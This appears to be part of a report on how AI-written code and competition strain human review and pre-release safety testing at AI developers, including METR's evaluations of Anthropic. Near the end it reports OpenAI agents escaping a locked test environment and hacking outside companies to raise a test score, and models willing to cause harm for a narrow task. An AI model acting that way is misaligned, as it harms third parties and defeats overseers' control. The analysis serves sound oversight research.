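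The respondents also described a stricter standard for approving AI-written code. When asked what most often convinces them to approve a change, 55% chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves if an AI wrote the code, compared with 29% if a person did. Tests of the risky behaviour were chosen by 24% for AI-written code and 41% for human-written code. Relying less on tests makes sense if the AI also wrote them.

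However, people may be less cautious than they say. In the controlled experiments with puzzles, time pressure made people accept more bad advice. The survey also asked about a reviewer who had already noticed that something was unverified, but someone who approves a change after a glance may never notice. Rahman and colleagues' respondents reported being much more cautious about AI-written code, yet Duma and colleagues found that people reviewed agents' work no more often than human work in the same projects.

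In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked the same 239 people about their workload. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 78% had seen an increase in the number to review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Many said they postpone or skip AI-written changes with vague descriptions (65%) or very large ones that nobody has split into parts (51%). About 13% said they review AI-written changes last.

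Overloaded reviewers can therefore let changes wait, which delays useful work but keeps unchecked code out, or approve them without looking. The survey mostly describes delays, and the Faros data suggest that companies are experiencing both. Rahman and colleagues found no robust link between how much pressure respondents reported and which safeguards they had adopted, but had too few responses to rule one out.

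Agarwal and colleagues looked for explanations in programmers' public writing. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads about code review, had a language model label passages in a sample of 3,100, and then worked out by hand which causes the writers linked to which effects. The resulting theory has 26 factors and 67 links between them. Their main conclusion is that AI can make review better or worse, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises its work.

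Faros found instead that companies with strong engineering practices suffered as much as the rest. Both could be right if those practices suited the amount of code people used to write and nobody has revised them since. The theory is best treated as a source of ideas to test, because enthusiastic early adopters and vendors write a disproportionate share of such articles.

### Urgency as an explanation

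Office work leaves fewer public records than programming, so researchers often have to ask people why they rely on AI. The answers may exaggerate the role of haste. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of situations that required an email. Participants chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft and explained why. The situations varied in urgency, the effort needed, the importance of the recipient and whether the email was routine.

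Urgency was the most common reason, appearing in 20% of the explanations, and participants later ranked it the most important of the four factors. But across the 16 situations, urgency had almost no correlation with what people chose. Effort had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match, so people wanted help with emails that were hard to write, whether or not they were in a hurry.

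Sixteen situations are too few to rule out a moderate effect of urgency, and even the best rule for predicting individual choices was right only 61% of the time. The experiment was also about wanting a draft, not checking one. Still, it is a reason to be cautious when workers say they skipped a check because they had no time. They may believe this and be wrong, in which case an easier check would help more than a longer deadline. Only about 1% of the explanations mentioned how easy a draft would be to verify.

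### Sorting changes by risk

Reviewers who can't check everything can spend most of their time where a mistake would do the most harm. Faros recommends human review for security, customer-facing services and other high-stakes systems. For the rest, it suggests that AI review alone may be enough, but no change should merge without any review. Osmani would also consider how long the code will be in use and how many people need to understand it. A prototype that its author will discard next week needs less review than a payment system that a team will maintain for years.

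Matching the length of each check to the risk of the change can save a lot of time. Suppose a company gets 100 pull requests a day and a full check takes half an hour, so checking them all fully takes 50 hours. If it instead spends an hour on each of the ten riskiest, 15 minutes on each of the next 30 and two minutes on each of the other 60, the total is 19.5 hours, even though the riskiest ten get twice as much time as before.

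If 2% of the changes in the group of 60 are riskier than they look, about six dangerous changes a week will get only two minutes of checking each. The company can estimate the real rate by picking five of the 60 at random each day and checking them fully, which takes another 2.5 hours. Over 20 working days, that would cover 100 supposedly safe changes and, at a 2% rate, find about two that belonged in a higher-risk group.

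Reviewers already accept some kinds of change more readily than others. Rahman and colleagues asked how willing people would be to accept different changes without further explanation if the automated tests had passed. For AI-written code, 74% were likely to accept a minor clean-up and 5% a change to security-sensitive code. Only 20% were likely to accept a reorganisation of code that supposedly left the program's behaviour unchanged, compared with 52% if a person had written it. That is a good reason to sort changes by what they touch instead of by how the author describes them, since an agent may honestly label a change as harmless and be mistaken.

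The size of a code change is not a reliable guide to its risk. A single wrong line in the code that checks passwords takes seconds to read but could expose every account. Osmani describes a January 2026 study, *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort*, which used file types and the size of a change to predict which of 33,707 agent-written pull requests would need a lot of work from reviewers. Such predictions can help a team plan its day, but they estimate reviewers' effort rather than the risk of a change.

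On his own projects, Osmani uses Claude Code and Codex to sort pull requests by risk. He spends a few minutes on those the tools label as safe and much longer on the others, and he never merges automatically. This saves time, but a flaw that the AI tools miss will be in the group he reads most quickly.

Using different AI reviewers may reduce that problem. Osmani reports a trial in which four tools examined 146 pull requests and flagged 617 places in the code. Of those places, 93% were flagged by only one tool, so adding a second tool makes the list of possible faults much longer. But the count includes false alarms and leaves out any fault that all four missed, so it doesn't show that the tools miss different faults.

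A limit on submissions reduces the amount of review work, whereas sorting only divides up the time available for it. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents suggested capping how many AI-written pull requests one contributor can have open at once. Submitters would then have to choose which changes were worth a reviewer's attention, instead of sending everything the agent produced. Such a cap would apply to everyone contributing to a project, but not across competing companies.

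## AI developers in competition with one another

AI developers sell AI systems and also use them to build the next ones, so they have two kinds of checking to do. They can test a new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing it, and their staff can review the code and research that existing models produce. Outside events rarely set a deadline for either check. A developer that wants another month of testing can release its model a month later, and a manager who wants someone to read every line can merge less code. When developers run short of time to check, it is mostly because they have chosen to hurry, and they usually give competition from rivals as the reason.

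Most of what outsiders know about these checks comes from people with something at stake, including executives, staff and testers who need the companies' permission to do their work.

### From six months of testing to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing new models from months to days, citing eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested models for it from outside. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises the story. According to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release and found worrying abilities only after two months. They had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was expected to release the following week. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI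 cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The two-month figure gives a rough idea of what a short test can miss. If testers work at a steady rate and need an average time *T* to find a particular danger, then in a test of length *t*

$$\text{chance of finding it} = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

With *T* at two months, six months of testing finds the danger 95% of the time and one week finds it 11% of the time. To do as well in a week, the testers would have to work about 26 times as fast. Automated tests could provide some of that speed, and people who have examined earlier models know where to look, so a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. But the sources also said the tests had become less thorough. They complained that OpenAI sometimes had them evaluate a less advanced version than the one it released, which extra time wouldn't fix.

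Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are." Asked about the story by the newsletter Obsolete, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Heidecke defended the shorter tests rather than denying them, so the newspaper's report is good evidence that testing time fell. It is weaker evidence about the cause. Its sources blamed competition, including from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, but testers are more likely to know how long they have than why a manager set the limit.

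### What outside evaluators got in 2026

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI, says it spent a month on the assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It then had 11 weeks at Anthropic alone, from 12 August to 29 October, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models itself.

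These periods are much longer than the few days of 2025, but they don't show that testing before release has recovered, because METR was assessing companies rather than whether a particular model was ready for release. An evaluator could spend 11 weeks examining a company's records and still miss something that a week of testing the model would reveal.

What evaluators may see and publish matters as much as how long they have. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither. Anthropic has since widened access, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, with company hardware and desks,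 according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). It also gave up any veto over whether they publish their risk analysis.

Critics doubt that this is an independent check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI labs. Unlike a bank under a supervisor, Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR can still embarrass a company by publishing its findings, but only if the company lets it see and publish enough.

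### Who reads Claude's code

Testing before release may come too late to catch every problem, because developers use models internally first. Brinsa points out that a model can be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. An error in its work could reach the successor before any outsider has examined the model that made it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Other developers seem to rely on AI in a similar way, since Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies.

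Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of their quality. But reviewers' workload depends on the number of lines. If a colleague needed 45 minutes to review an engineer's daily output in 2024, eight times as much would take six hours.

Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it. It says that if they can't keep up with Claude, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Such a bottleneck would be reassuring in one way, because reviewers hold up the work only if the company waits for them. According to the argument from haste, the company will stop waiting if it is under enough pressure.

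So far, Anthropic has added an AI reviewer, Claude, which checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. In a test on past code, the company found that this would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is well worth having. But Anthropic says its engineers wrote that code, and Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in code it wrote itself. Claude's approval of its own work also does not count as verification.

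The company's evidence that Claude's work is good has a similar weakness. Staff now correct Claude or take over from it less often, and its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, partly by whether the user had to correct anything. Fewer corrections could mean that the code is better or that users no longer check it closely.

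Research can be harder to check than code. In one project, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week closing about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People had written the scoring rules in advance, so success was easy to measure. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and nobody could have learned that from the score alone.

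Anthropic also quotes employees, some of whom are enthusiastic. One describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is only one anonymous remark, but someone in that position could no longer have checked the work.

### Reviews that arrive late and partly blacked out

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's case that using AI to automate research posed little risk of catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

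In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues considered a different danger, that the models' own aims might lead them to cause a catastrophe. They questioned Anthropic's methods but affirmed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Their conclusion covers only models that existed by mid-July, so it is little evidence about better ones.

METR's findings on speed suggest how soon that might matter. Most of the team concluded that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about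 12 times faster. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) had earlier concluded from an eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the code was as good as before, though some colleagues disagreed.

Faster progress makes outside reviews go out of date sooner. METR published its November review 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If progress had doubled in speed, Anthropic would have advanced as far in those 16 weeks as it previously did in about seven months.

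Readers also have little means of checking METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is believable, since details that would let outsiders verify a lab's progress may also help competitors copy it. It shows that rivalry can weaken checking even when everyone has enough time. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

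Even complete evidence might not show whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. If so, nobody can say how long checking should take, because there is no standard that a longer test could meet.

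### A weaker promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the dangers of its own models. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whose list of complaints Mowshowitz reproduces, says the policy's third version, from 2026, dropped the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin also objects that a second set of rules, Anthropic's frontier compliance framework, has no binding provisions on using models inside the company.

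Amodei replied publicly to the list. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic has made many sacrifices for safety, and that it can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

Flexibility is valuable when nobody knows what a future model will be like, and a badly written promise could force a pause that helps no one. But the promise was most useful when a rival was close behind and the risks were unclear, which is also when a company would want to escape it. Without the promise, Anthropic's restraint depends on what its leaders decide at the time. Rivals also can't count on Anthropic to pause, so they have less reason to slow down in return.

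### Developers that did wait

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the second half of 2026 without a law requiring it. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents to poor operational security and to models willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Cotra notes that both companies then reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

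Tan's race model predicts that small disasters won't deter competitors, because whoever is first still gets the prize. These disasters did deter them, at least briefly. The companies sometimes slowed down only after something had gone wrong.

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models.

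The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a reputation for responsibility was worth a lot of money. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably produce a whistleblower. Outsiders can't tell from the essay alone whether the pause is genuine. But it is much easier to establish whether a large training run has started than whether a model is safe, so METR's embedded staff could usefully check this claim.

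### What six weeks and 14 days buy

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would use up half of a three-month lead, but it may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks.

The delay Amodei announced applies to pretraining, so Anthropic's researchers can presumably keep improving their methods in the meantime and use what they find when the training run starts. Rivals also keep working. To the extent that Anthropic's research continues, the six-week delay shortens the company's lead by less than six weeks, which makes the delay both a smaller sacrifice and a smaller benefit.

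Besides slowing progress, the delay is meant to give engineers time to secure the weights. They get the full six weeks even if the dangerous model arrives only slightly later. If they finish a protection that would otherwise have come after training began, the delay could matter much more than its effect on the pace of progress alone.

The 14-day wait bears more directly on human checking, because it creates a gap between receiving a new AI and relying on its research. Suppose a new model would make research *g* times as fast. Doing without it for 14 days sets the company back by

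$$14 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right) \text{ days}$$

If a developer waits two weeks to check a new model before using it for research, its research is set back by 2.3 days if the model makes research 20% faster, and by seven days if it doubles the speed. This setback is small now but will grow as models contribute more, so the pressure to drop the wait will increase just when the check matters most.

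Two weeks also seems short, judging by the GPT-4 testers' experience. If finding a danger takes two months on average, the earlier formula gives a 21% chance of finding it in 14 days. Anthropic has better tools, and its staff can prepare tests before training ends, so the real chance may be much higher. The wait helps only if people use it to examine the model. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

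### Why staff and executives asked for joint limits

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios, it urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and argued that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any single lab from slowing down alone.

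Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Altman said he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development. He also said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, so the petition isn't independent evidence of what staff would have asked for.

The employees reason as the race models do: a common rule removes the penalty for being careful. A commenter on the StanislavKrym post illustrates this with numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and only 60% when someone else does, Anthropic makes the outcome worse by stopping alone. The 80% estimate is the weak point, because every developer can believe that it is the careful one, but they can't all be right. If each acts on its own estimate, they all race, and the outcome depends on the real odds rather than on those estimates.

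OpenAI paused its training for a time and Anthropic put off a training run, so the claim that no developer can slow down alone is literally false. Executives also have an obvious interest in that claim, because it excuses their speed until a law arrives. It is more defensible to say that a developer can slow down alone for weeks, but not for the months or years that a serious danger might require. It is still unknown whether even a delay of weeks does a developer much harm, because Anthropic's delay won't end until January at the earliest.

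Competition can also spread caution. Amodei says he tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such conversations, rivals become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite such practices because they think it will help them get hired. He also thinks even the best practices on offer are still inadequate. Recruiting may spread practices that are easy to adopt, but it gives a rival little reason to copy a year-long delay.

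Anthropic has sometimes spoken as though caution and speed were inseparable. After the White House accord, it said that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark on Calvin's list. Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled that better. If every developer believed the remark, none could take time to check its own work when doing so meant letting another go first.

### An accord without a speed limit

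Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI.

Voluntary promises have tended not to last. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) gives the example of a 2024 pledge by leading AI companies to limit AI's risks to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and the 2025 Munich Security Conference made no effort to replace it. Without penalties, a company that fell behind could leave the White House accord with few legal consequences, though its rivals and the public might notice.

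Amodei wants legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over the building of its successors, and measures to control the overall pace of frontier AI development. He would let states pass stronger laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In October, critics attacked a leaked draft bill from Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, another proposed law. Calvin objected that it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei's November position is stricter than the draft, but the bills that Anthropic's lobbyists support will be better evidence of the company's intentions than either text.

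Compulsory testing before release would protect that check from a race to launch, since no rival could gain by skipping it. It would do much less to address a company's internal use of a model in the months before release. Evaluators inside the company could see that use, and a speed limit would reduce the reward for rushing it. A law with all five elements would therefore come close to a common rule for both checks, but Congress would need time to pass it and regulators to apply it. If developers improve their models twice as fast as before, the models will advance about as much in each year of waiting as they used to in two.

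An American law also wouldn't apply to Chinese developers. Amodei says the American lead over them is rarely more than six to 12 months, but argues that this is enough to allow reasonable precautions. He supports three bills aimed at restraining China (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), which could help preserve that lead and would also protect Anthropic from foreign competitors. A six-week delay fits easily within such a lead, but a limit lasting years would need either an agreement with China or much more confidence that Chinese developers couldn't catch up.
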